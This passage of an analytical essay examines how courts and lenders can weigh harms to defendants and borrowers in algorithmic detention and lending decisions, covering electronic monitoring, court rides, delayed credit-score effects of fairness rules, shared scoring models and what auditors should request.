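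The alternative is to give everyone's detention the same value. If the court uses the average of the two costs, $8,050, the threshold is about 20 percent for both men, and the court detains both. The total net benefit is then $7,900, which is $1,800 less than the $9,700 it would be if the court released the first man. People who value equal liberty may accept that loss. The court could also use a single value for losses that depend on wealth and individual values for those that don't, such as the harm to a defendant who is seriously ill or has sole care of a child. This seems better than either extreme, but someone would have to decide whether losses such as a home should get a single value or individual ones.

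### A similar dispute about punishment

Legal scholars have debated a similar problem in prison sentencing. In *The Subjective Experience of Punishment* (2009), Adam Kolber argued that if two people get the same sentence and one suffers much more, the state has punished that person more severely. In *The Comparative Nature of Punishment*, he added that we should measure a punishment by how much worse off it leaves a person than before. By that measure, a rich man is punished more severely than a homeless man in an identical cell, because the rich man has lost more. This is the more-to-lose problem again, and few people would conclude that rich offenders should get shorter sentences.

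John Bronsteen, Christopher Buccafusco and Jonathan Masur agree that experience matters, but their *Happiness and Punishment* (2009) focuses on how it changes over time. People adapt to much of prison life, while the unemployment, illness and broken relationships that often follow can keep making them unhappy. Even a short sentence can therefore do lasting harm, and a longer one may add less suffering than its length suggests. Critics such as David Gray, Dan Markel and Chad Flanders reply that the punishment is the loss of liberty the state imposes, so equal sentences can be equal punishments even if they feel different.

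The critics' reply is weaker before trial, because the court is not yet allowed to punish the defendant. If the court justifies detention by comparing harms, it has a reason to count the actual harm. The work on adaptation also supports Yang's choice to predict lost jobs and homes instead of distress. But neither point justifies jailing a man because he has no job to lose.

### Monitoring as a third option

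So far the court has had only two options. Yang's Example 6 adds electronic monitoring, usually with an ankle bracelet that tracks where the defendant goes. The table shows each option's benefit minus its cost, compared with release without conditions.

| Group | Number | Detention | Monitoring | Best decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High risk | 10 | 100 − 70 = 30 | 60 − 40 = 20 | Detain |
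| Medium risk | 60 | 50 − 50 = 0 | 40 − 30 = 10 | Monitor |
| Low risk | 30 | 40 − 50 = −10 | 20 − 25 = −5 | Release |

If the figures are amounts per defendant, the best decisions produce a total net benefit of 10 × 30 + 60 × 10 = 900. Without monitoring, the court could achieve at most 300. Monitoring everyone would produce 650, because it would burden low-risk defendants for too little benefit.

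Monitoring is worth offering here only because the court counts the defendants' losses. Suppose the only costs it counted were those to taxpayers, 5 for detention and 2 for monitoring. Detention would then have a higher net benefit than monitoring for high-risk defendants (95 versus 58), medium-risk defendants (45 versus 38) and low-risk defendants (35 versus 18), so the court would detain everyone.

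The numbers in Example 6 are invented, but Rivera (2022), in *Release, Detain, or Surveil?*, estimated the actual effects of monitoring in Cook County, Illinois, using the nearly random assignment of judges from 2013 to 2015. Compared with jail, monitoring led to more missed court dates and low-level charges, but defendants were less likely to be incarcerated later, and the cost of their later crimes fell or stayed about the same. Compared with release, monitoring reduced missed court dates and probably some minor crime, but it also led to new charges for breaking its rules, including "escape". Even under generous assumptions, it prevented less than $10,000 of crime for the average defendant, and possibly none. Rivera concludes that monitoring is probably an adequate substitute for jail but may not be worth its costs compared with release. This makes Example 6's gain of 10 over release for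 medium-risk defendants doubtful.

How much monitoring harms a defendant depends on the program's rules. According to Chicago Appleseed's *The Impact of the Pretrial Fairness Act on Electronic Monitoring*, people on monitors in Cook County are now guaranteed two days of movement, but still have trouble getting permission to leave home for other needs, such as work. A monitored defendant who can't go to work can lose their job, just as a jailed defendant can. In Example 6, if the cost of monitoring for the medium-risk group rose from 30 to 45, monitoring would be worse than release.

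A court with a limited number of places in a program also has to choose who gets them. For a time, Cook County recommended supervised release, which included electronic monitoring, for defendants above certain risk scores. Liu and colleagues estimated that supervision reduced missed court dates somewhat more among higher-risk defendants, but also that it had a larger effect for white non-Hispanic defendants than for Black and white Hispanic defendants. Choosing people by how much supervision helps them would therefore select a different group than choosing them by risk. Liu and colleagues warn that these estimates are too preliminary to settle policy.

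### Rides to court

Some people miss court because they can't get there. The judge then typically issues a warrant, and the person may spend days or weeks in jail after their next encounter with police. *Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2021) develops a method for deciding who should get a free ride to court when there isn't enough money for everyone.

Policymakers first state how much they value each outcome. They can, for example, give more weight to the attendance of people who often encounter police, since a warrant is more likely to put them in jail. Here, allowing for unequal harm directs help toward people in a worse position, unlike in the example of the two men. Researchers then estimate how much a ride would raise each person's chance of appearing. Finally, a computer finds the allocation within the budget that maximizes

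average benefit per client − λ × differences in spending between groups.

The number λ is the benefit that policymakers will give up for more equal spending.

Spending differs because rides cost more for people who live farther from court. Suppose a ride costs $5 per mile and guarantees attendance. A woman who lives 2 miles away and has a 70 percent chance of coming without help needs a $10 ride, so the program gains 0.03 appearances per dollar. A man who lives 10 miles away and has a 50 percent chance needs a $50 ride, so the program gains only 0.01 appearances per dollar. A program that maximizes attendance helps the woman first, although the man is more likely to miss court without a ride.

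Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found this pattern in 22,283 cases from the public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California, where Vietnamese clients tend to live farther from the courthouse. Maximizing attendance on a budget of about $80,000 would mean spending an average of $7.40 on each white client and $5.38 on each Vietnamese client.

They then simulated a program that had to learn who benefits from a ride, a transit voucher or no help. Each simulation covered 1,000 clients, with a budget of $5 per client. An ordinary randomized trial assigns help by chance throughout. The adaptive methods updated their estimates after each client and gave help where it seemed useful, while still trying options with uncertain effects. The two best adaptive methods produced more benefit during the learning period than the randomized trial and learned good rules sooner. With λ at 0.004, the program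 would accept a loss of 0.4 percentage points of attendance to bring a group's average spending a dollar closer to the overall average. At that setting, one of the two best methods spent $2.79 per Vietnamese client, compared with $1.64 when λ was zero. The clients' records were real, but their responses to the help were simulated, so the results don't show that rides work.

In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) asked 144 Americans what they want from such a program in an imaginary city with equal numbers of Black and white residents, where Black residents live farther from court. In a simulation of such a city, the most efficient allocation of rides gave about 30 percent of them to Black residents and led to 730 more court appearances. Giving Black residents half of the rides led to 710 more.

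Only 19 percent of respondents chose the allocation that minimized incarceration. The most common choice was to give Black residents half the rides, and the average share was 55 percent. In a version of the poll with 136 respondents, Democrats and Republicans both preferred about half on average, though opinions varied widely within each party.

The poll gives some reason to doubt that the public would accept a net-benefit tool that only maximizes the total. But an even split in this city would lose only about 3 percent of the extra appearances, and people might choose differently if it lost 30 percent. They may also think differently about allocating rides than about allocating jail.

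### Reminders

Text messages are cheap enough for a court to send to everyone. Alissa Fishbane, Aurélie Ouss and Anuj Shah tested them in New York City on people summoned for minor offenses. *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court* (2020) reports that the messages reduced missed court dates by 21 percent and that a clearer summons form reduced them by 13 percent. *Automated reminders reduce incarceration for missed court dates* describes a study of 5,709 public defender clients in Santa Clara County. Judges issued warrants for missed court dates for 9.7 percent of the clients who got reminders and 12.1 percent of those who didn't.

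Text message reminders can change whom a court should detain. If a defendant has a 40 percent chance of missing court and a reminder reduces it by a fifth, the chance falls to 32 percent. A court that detains people above 35 percent should then release this defendant. A score based on records from before the court sent reminders would still be 40 percent. Liu and colleagues cite the term "zombie predictions" for scores that overestimate risk because they ignore recent reforms.

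A court can also make a missed date less harmful. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest that discouraging judges from issuing warrants might reduce jail time more simply and effectively than paying for rides. More people might then miss court, but reminders and other help could offset some of that.

### Smaller loans and easier payments

A bank can offer an applicant a smaller loan instead of refusing. The earlier applicant had an 80 percent chance of repaying 1,000 marks at 10 percent interest. On average, the bank would lose 120 marks on that loan, while she would gain 7.8 points compared with a refusal. Suppose she has a 95 percent chance of repaying a 300-mark loan at the same rate because the payments fit her budget, and that, compared with a refusal, this loan is worth 6 points to her if she repays and −2 if she defaults. On average, she would then gain 5.6 points and the bank would earn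 13.5 marks.

If the bank can only make the large loan or refuse, it should make the loan when it is willing to give up at least 15 marks per point. If it can also offer the small loan, the large one is best only when the bank is willing to give up at least 61 marks per point. But if the borrower needs 1,000 marks to repair her car, a loan of 300 may leave her with a debt and no working car. A bank could also use small loans to replace large ones that customers would have repaid.

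Changing the payment dates is another option. Erica Field, Rohini Pande and colleagues tested this with small-business borrowers in Kolkata, India. Borrowers who got two extra months before their first payment invested more in their businesses and had higher profits years later, but they defaulted more often. In another trial, borrowers who paid monthly were less anxious about repaying than those who paid weekly. Like the pawnshop's plan with monthly payments, the extra months help the average borrower at the lender's expense.

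### Mild options for people who would have gone free

Critics of electronic monitoring worry about net-widening, where courts impose a milder measure on people they would otherwise have left alone. According to UCLA Law's *Electronic Monitoring in Los Angeles*, the number of people on pretrial monitoring in Los Angeles County rose from 24 in 2015 to 1,284 in 2021. In 2020, only 45 percent of those monitored through the county's supervised release program completed it successfully.

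The increase doesn't prove that net-widening occurred, because some of these people might otherwise have been in jail. In Example 6, monitoring a medium-risk defendant whom the court would have jailed gains 10, while monitoring a low-risk defendant whom it would have released loses 5. The program therefore does more harm than good if it includes more than twice as many such low-risk defendants as medium-risk ones. The real losses could be larger, since someone who would have gone home without conditions may go to jail for breaking the monitoring rules.

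Judges have a reason to make this mistake. The public may blame them if a released defendant commits a crime, but few people notice when a defendant wears an ankle bracelet unnecessarily. Yang acknowledges that monitoring probably causes some net-widening but asks whether its costs are large enough to make jail the better choice. Comparing monitoring with jail is fair for a defendant who would otherwise be in jail, but for everyone else the court should compare monitoring with release.

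A court could require the judge to decide first whether they would jail the defendant if monitoring were unavailable, and to offer monitoring only if the answer is yes. A judge who wants to use monitoring can still say yes too easily, so the court should also track how many people it jails and how many it releases without conditions. If arrests and charges stay about the same, but monitoring grows, unconditional releases fall and the number of people jailed doesn't drop, the court is probably monitoring people it would otherwise have released without conditions.

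## Check what the rule does to people over time

A payoff table covers one decision, so it usually leaves out how that decision changes a person who later faces another one. A defendant who pleads guilty to get out of jail leaves with a conviction, which can raise his PSA score if the police arrest him again. A borrower who defaults has a lower credit score when he applies at the next bank.

Predictions can also help cause what they predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that charges more interest to customers its model rates as risky. The higher payments make those customers more likely to default.

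### From one loan to a group's credit scores

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model what a lending rule does to a group's average credit score. The model has two functions of the repayment probability p. One is the bank's expected profit, as in the earlier payoff table. The other is the expected change in the borrower's score. In their experiment, repaying raises the score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150, so the expected change is

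75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150.

This is positive when p is above two thirds. A bank that charges 25 percent interest and loses the whole loan on default lends only when p is above 80 percent. An applicant with a 75 percent chance of repaying would gain about 19 points on average from a loan the bank refuses.

Liu and colleagues plot an outcome curve to get from one applicant to a group. The horizontal axis shows the share of the group that gets loans, starting with the safest applicants. The vertical axis shows the average change in score across the whole group, including people without loans. Suppose a group has five equal bands, with repayment probabilities of 90, 84, 70, 50 and 30 percent.

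| Share of the group with loans | Repayment probability of the last band added | Average change in that band's score | Average change in the whole group's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 90% | +52.5 | +10.5 |
| 40% | 84% | +39 | +18.3 |
| 60% | 70% | +7.5 | +19.8 |
| 80% | 50% | −37.5 | +12.3 |
| 100% | 30% | −82.5 | −4.2 |

The curve peaks at 60 percent because the 70 percent band is the last one whose scores rise on average. Under its own rule, the bank that charges 25 percent interest lends to 40 percent of the group, so lending to 60 percent would be an improvement. At 80 percent, the average score still rises, but by less than under the bank's own rule, which Liu and colleagues call relative harm. At 100 percent, the average score falls, which they call active harm.

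They prove that a bank maximizing profit never causes active harm if its break-even repayment probability is above the borrower's. That assumption is reasonable for ordinary banks, which can lose the whole loan but earn only the interest. It is less reasonable for expensive credit. A lender that charges more than 50 percent interest breaks even at a repayment probability below two thirds, and the pawnshops in Mexico City profit from default. So the guarantee doesn't cover the lenders that seem most likely to hurt their customers.

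### When equal rates lower scores

Suppose the bank lends to 80 percent of a large group and to 40 percent of the much smaller group in the table. A regulator then requires equal acceptance rates. The bank could refuse more people in the large group, but it makes most of its profit there. It is cheaper to raise the small group's rate to nearly 80 percent, well past the peak of the curve, and the incentive to do this is stronger when the group is smaller.

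Equal opportunity, which requires equal approval rates among people who would repay, can also push lending past the peak. It can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. Suppose 30 percent of that group have a 95 percent chance of repaying and the rest have a 10 percent chance, while half of the other group have a 90 percent chance and half have a 60 percent chance. A bank that requires at least an 80 percent chance of repayment lends to 30 percent of the disadvantaged group and 50 percent of the other. But among people who would repay, it approves about 80 percent of the disadvantaged group and only 60 percent of the other. To equalize those rates, the bank may refuse some disadvantaged applicants it would otherwise accept.

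Liu and colleagues tested the rules on 301,536 credit scores from 2003. Black people made up 18 percent of the population and white people the rest. They modeled two banks, one that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, and one that loses ten times as much.

| | Loses 4 times as much | Loses 10 times as much |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bank lends above | 80% | 91% |
| Borrower's score rises on average above | 67% | 67% |
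| Equal acceptance rates | Black applicants' average score falls | No active harm |
| Equal opportunity | No active harm | No active harm |
| Profit alone | No active harm | No active harm |

At the first bank, requiring equal acceptance rates led to too many loans, while requiring equal opportunity changed Black applicants' scores by about as much as seeking profit alone. The second bank lends too little when it seeks only profit, because it refuses everyone whose chance of repaying is between 67 and 91 percent, although a loan would raise their scores on average. A fairness requirement that makes this bank lend more can bring lending to the group closer to the level that raises its average score most. The same requirement can therefore help or harm the same people, depending on the lender's margins.

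If someone can predict these outcomes well, Liu and colleagues suggest directly maximizing the disadvantaged group's average score, subject to a cap on lost profit. If one person from each band in the earlier table applies for a one-dollar loan, the bank earns 17.5 cents in total by lending to the safest two and 5 cents by lending to the safest three. With a cap of 12.5 cents, it lends to the third person too. A higher cap would not add the fourth, because that loan would lower the group's average score.

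Garg, Kim and Reingold (2019), in *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness*, argue that the harm can come from poor information about one group rather than from the fairness requirement. Suppose half of a group would certainly repay and half would certainly default, but the bank's model gives everyone a 50 percent chance of repaying. The model is calibrated, but any loans the bank makes go to a random mix of the two halves and lower borrowers' credit scores by an average of 37.5 points. With better information, the bank could lend only to those who would repay and raise their scores by 75 points each. This is a good reason to try improving the data before giving up on equal acceptance. Better data won't help if some people's repayment really is harder to predict, and Garg and colleagues admit that it may be impossible to tell whether that is the case.

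If a bank systematically overestimates a group's risk, it lends the group too little. Liu and colleagues show that pushing the bank to lend more is then more likely to help the group.

### What the credit score leaves out

The model assumes that a refusal has no effect on the applicant's score. Liu and colleagues say that a refused application may lower it slightly, and show how to add a separate effect for refusals. This could greatly change which applicants are better off with a loan. If refused applicants lose 30 points on average, perhaps because they turn to a payday lender and fall behind, a loan is better for the score than a refusal when 225p − 150 is above −30. The chance of repayment, p, then has to be above 53 percent instead of 67 percent.

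A credit score is also a poor measure of wellbeing. Someone who repays by skipping meals gains the same 75 points as someone who repays easily. The mathematics works for any measure of wellbeing that rises with the chance of repayment, but another measure would need its own values in place of the 75 and 150. Those two numbers are assumptions even for credit scores.

Averages also hide losses. Applicants with a 75 percent chance of repaying gain 19 points on average, but out of every four, three gain 75 points and one loses 150. The model covers only one round of lending. Liu and colleagues chose this limit partly because, over longer periods, changes in the wider economy might matter more than the bank's decisions.

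### When a fairer rule is better for both sides

On a Pareto front, a bank can make its lending fairer only by giving up profit. But the front describes the people who apply today, and some of them will return with better or worse scores. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, ask whether the tradeoff survives this change. Each rule they compare minimizes

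(1 − λ) × the bank's loss + λ × unfairness,

where λ is the weight on fairness. They let the applicants' scores change after the bank's decisions, apply the same rule again, and compare the results in this second round.

A bank expects to break even on a one-dollar loan at 25 percent interest if the applicant has exactly an 80 percent chance of repaying. If the applicant repays and this raises the chance of repaying the next loan to 90 percent, the bank expects to earn 12.5 cents on that loan. If the applicant defaults, the bank refuses the next loan and loses nothing more. Accepting the applicant therefore brings an expected gain of 0.8 × 12.5 = 10 cents in the second round. Applicants slightly below 80 percent bring almost the same gain, and the expected loss on their first loans is small.

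Whether fairness helps in this way depends partly on how the bank measures it. The Rawlsian version measures unfairness as the worse-off group's loss, such as its refusal rate. Giving this more weight never lowers either group's acceptance rate. Valdrighi and colleagues prove a result that holds if accepting disadvantaged applicants at the bank's break-even point leaves them, on average, in a state that costs the bank less than refusing them would. In that case, if the bank gives fairness no weight or very little, some rule with more weight on fairness would leave at least one side better off in the second round and neither worse off.

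Under the egalitarian version, unfairness is the gap between the groups. The bank can shrink the gap by refusing people from the advantaged group, including some who would have been profitable. For both sides to benefit, the bank must gain more on the disadvantaged group than it loses on the advantaged one. The disadvantaged group must also not overtake the advantaged group, since that could open a gap in the opposite direction.

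Valdrighi and colleagues simulated 500,000 applicants using the same credit data as Liu and colleagues. The bank lost 5 units on a default and earned 1 on a repaid loan, a default lowered the score by 150 points, and a refusal lowered it by 50. Under the Rawlsian version, the results were:

| Points gained by repaying | Every weight below this was a mistake | Score threshold for Black applicants at that weight |
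| --- | --- | --- |
| 37.5 | 0.09 | About 620 |
| 75 | 0.19 | About 580 |
| 150 | 0.27 | About 550 |

A bank maximizing only its immediate profit would set the threshold for Black applicants at about 655. The threshold for white applicants did not change. Under the egalitarian version, where repaying earned 75 points, the bank did best in the second round by ignoring fairness, because trying to close the gap led it to refuse too many profitable white applicants.

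These weights depend on the units of profit and unfairness, so another lender shouldn't copy the 0.19. The comparison also leaves out the bank's losses in the first round, which grow as the threshold falls further below break-even. The rules use separate thresholds by race, which American law may forbid. Valdrighi and colleagues add that fairness may be worth having even when it costs the bank something.

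### A falling loss can be bad news

The institution's results can also improve because its subjects are doing worse. Suppose a bank measures its loss by the number of wrong predictions, including refusals of people who would have repaid. Refusing an applicant with a 45 percent chance of repaying then counts as 0.45 mistakes on average. If the bank instead lends to this applicant, who defaults and later reapplies with a 15 percent chance of repaying, refusing them counts as only 0.15 mistakes on average, so the bank looks more accurate.

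Valdrighi and colleagues reproduced this in a simulation where defaults lowered scores and nothing could raise them. As the weight on fairness grew, Black applicants became less likely to repay, while the bank's accuracy improved. A loss based on profit did not show this misleading improvement.

Equal opportunity can mislead in a similar way, because it counts only refused applicants who would have repaid. If refusals damage people's finances enough, fewer of them would have repaid, and the measured unfairness falls. Courts could make the same mistake with bail. If a defendant loses his job because he was jailed and is arrested again a year later, the tool that rated him high risk at the second hearing will look accurate.

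### When every lender uses the same model

How a refusal affects an applicant depends on what other lenders do. Suppose three banks each refuse half of all applicants. If their decisions are independent, all three refuse 12.5 percent of applicants. If they use the same score and the same cutoff, all three refuse the same 50 percent.

Albanesi and Vamossy point out that American lenders rely on the same few scores, and about 11 percent of consumers have no score. Their machine-learning model predicted default significantly better than those scores did, using the same kind of credit report data, so some of the people whom every lender refuses are probably good risks.

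A hard cutoff can exclude many people. According to *Hidden Tails* (2026), the online lender LendingClub received 390,644 applications in 2012 that it either rejected or turned into loans with a known outcome. About 181,000 of these applications came from people with scores below 660, and none resulted in a loan. If other lenders had used the same cutoff, these people would have had nowhere else to borrow.

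The best evidence that shared models produce repeated rejections comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) covers 3.4 million people who applied to 156 employers, all using models from the vendor pymetrics, which scores applicants on how they play online games. Of those who applied to four positions, 10 percent got a negative recommendation for all four. With an average rejection rate of 42 percent, independent decisions would have rejected roughly 3 percent from all four. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4 percent got a negative recommendation for all ten. By contrast, when other researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies, the share rejected everywhere was about what independent decisions would produce.

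Bommasani and colleagues also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's models. Every applicant would have received a positive recommendation from at least 52 of them. But people would have to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of rejection from all of them below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. In the simulated job market of *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), applicants were most often rejected by every firm when all the firms used the same model. Using different models from the same company made much less difference.

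Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that employers sharing a model increases the number of people excluded. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people go without a job either way, and a shared model only changes which ten. They also think discrimination may be easier to find and remove in one model than in many.

Hedden and Raghavan's argument is weaker for lending, because the number of loans isn't fixed. A bank usually lends to anyone above its threshold if it has the money, and they accept that when every institution uses a fixed cutoff, applicants do better with a variety of models. Some of the extra loans wouldn't help the borrower, though. If five banks refuse an applicant and a sixth accepts, the sixth may have overestimated the applicant's chance of repaying. If the true chance is 60 percent, the loan lowers the applicant's credit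 score by 15 points on average.

A shared model also makes mistakes harder to discover. If no bank lends to people with scores below 660, nobody learns how many of them would have repaid. Hedden and Raghavan consider this lack of exploration perhaps the best objection to using a single model.

A bank can include all this in the applicant's payoff table. In the earlier example, for an applicant who would repay, a refusal was worth +9 if another bank lent to them and −6 if none did and the need was urgent. If seven in ten of these applicants find another bank, the average value of a refusal is 0.7 × 9 − 0.3 × 6 = 4.5 points. If only one in ten does, the average is −4.5. With the earlier 1,000-mark loan and an exchange rate of 10 marks per point, the threshold for lending then falls from 87 to 81 percent. The bank should therefore be more lenient when its competitors use the same score, even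 if nothing about its own applicants has changed.

### What an auditor should ask for

An auditor should begin with the two payoff tables, one for the institution and one for the subject. Each entry needs a baseline and a source, which might be a survey, a trial or a guess. Guesses are common even in careful research. Using the same credit data, Liu and colleagues assumed that a refused applicant loses nothing, while Valdrighi and colleagues assumed a loss of 50 points.

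Then the auditor should ask for the results at a range of exchange rates. Take a $1,000 loan at 25 percent interest, and let m be the number of dollars the bank will give up to raise an applicant's credit score by one point. If a default lowers the score by D points and a repayment raises it by 75, the bank lends when

p > (1,000 + mD) / (1,250 + m(75 + D)).

| Dollars per point (m) | Default costs 75 points | Default costs 150 points | Default costs 300 points |
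| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 77% | 78% | 80% |
| 5 | 69% | 74% | 80% |
| 10 | 64% | 71% | 80% |

An applicant with an 85 percent chance of repaying gets the loan in every case, and one with a 60 percent chance never does. These choices affect only applicants whose chance is between 64 and 80 percent, so the auditor should ask how many fall in that range. The dispute over weights hardly matters if 2 percent do, but if 30 percent do, the bank needs good reasons for the exchange rate it chose. The last column shows that better data can sometimes settle the dispute. If a default really loses the borrower 300 points, the borrower breaks even at the same probability as the bank, and the exchange rate makes no difference.

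The auditor also needs to know what happened to people after the decision, including those the institution refused or detained. This means tracking later borrowing, missed bills and hardship as well as repayment for a bank, and jobs, housing and later arrests for a court. A small randomized trial, like the one in South Africa, would show how a bank's refusals affect people. The auditor should also check whether subjects have become more or less likely to repay or reoffend, in case the institution's results have improved in ways that left them worse off.

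Totals can conceal problems. Across all of the vendor's positions, Bommasani and colleagues found that Black applicants passed 52.5 percent of the time and white applicants 58.3 percent. This meets the American guideline for employers, under which a group's rate should be at least four fifths of the highest group's. But when they examined each position separately, about 11 percent fell short for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin. A bank should likewise report outcomes for each loan product, and a court system for each courthouse.

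Finally, the auditor should ask who is responsible for the weights. This should be someone at the institution, not at the company that built the score, who can explain why the institution chose its exchange rate and has the authority to change it when outcomes are worse than expected. If the institution can't name anyone, the auditor can calculate the rate that the current threshold implies and ask the chief judge or the head of lending whether they are willing to defend it.
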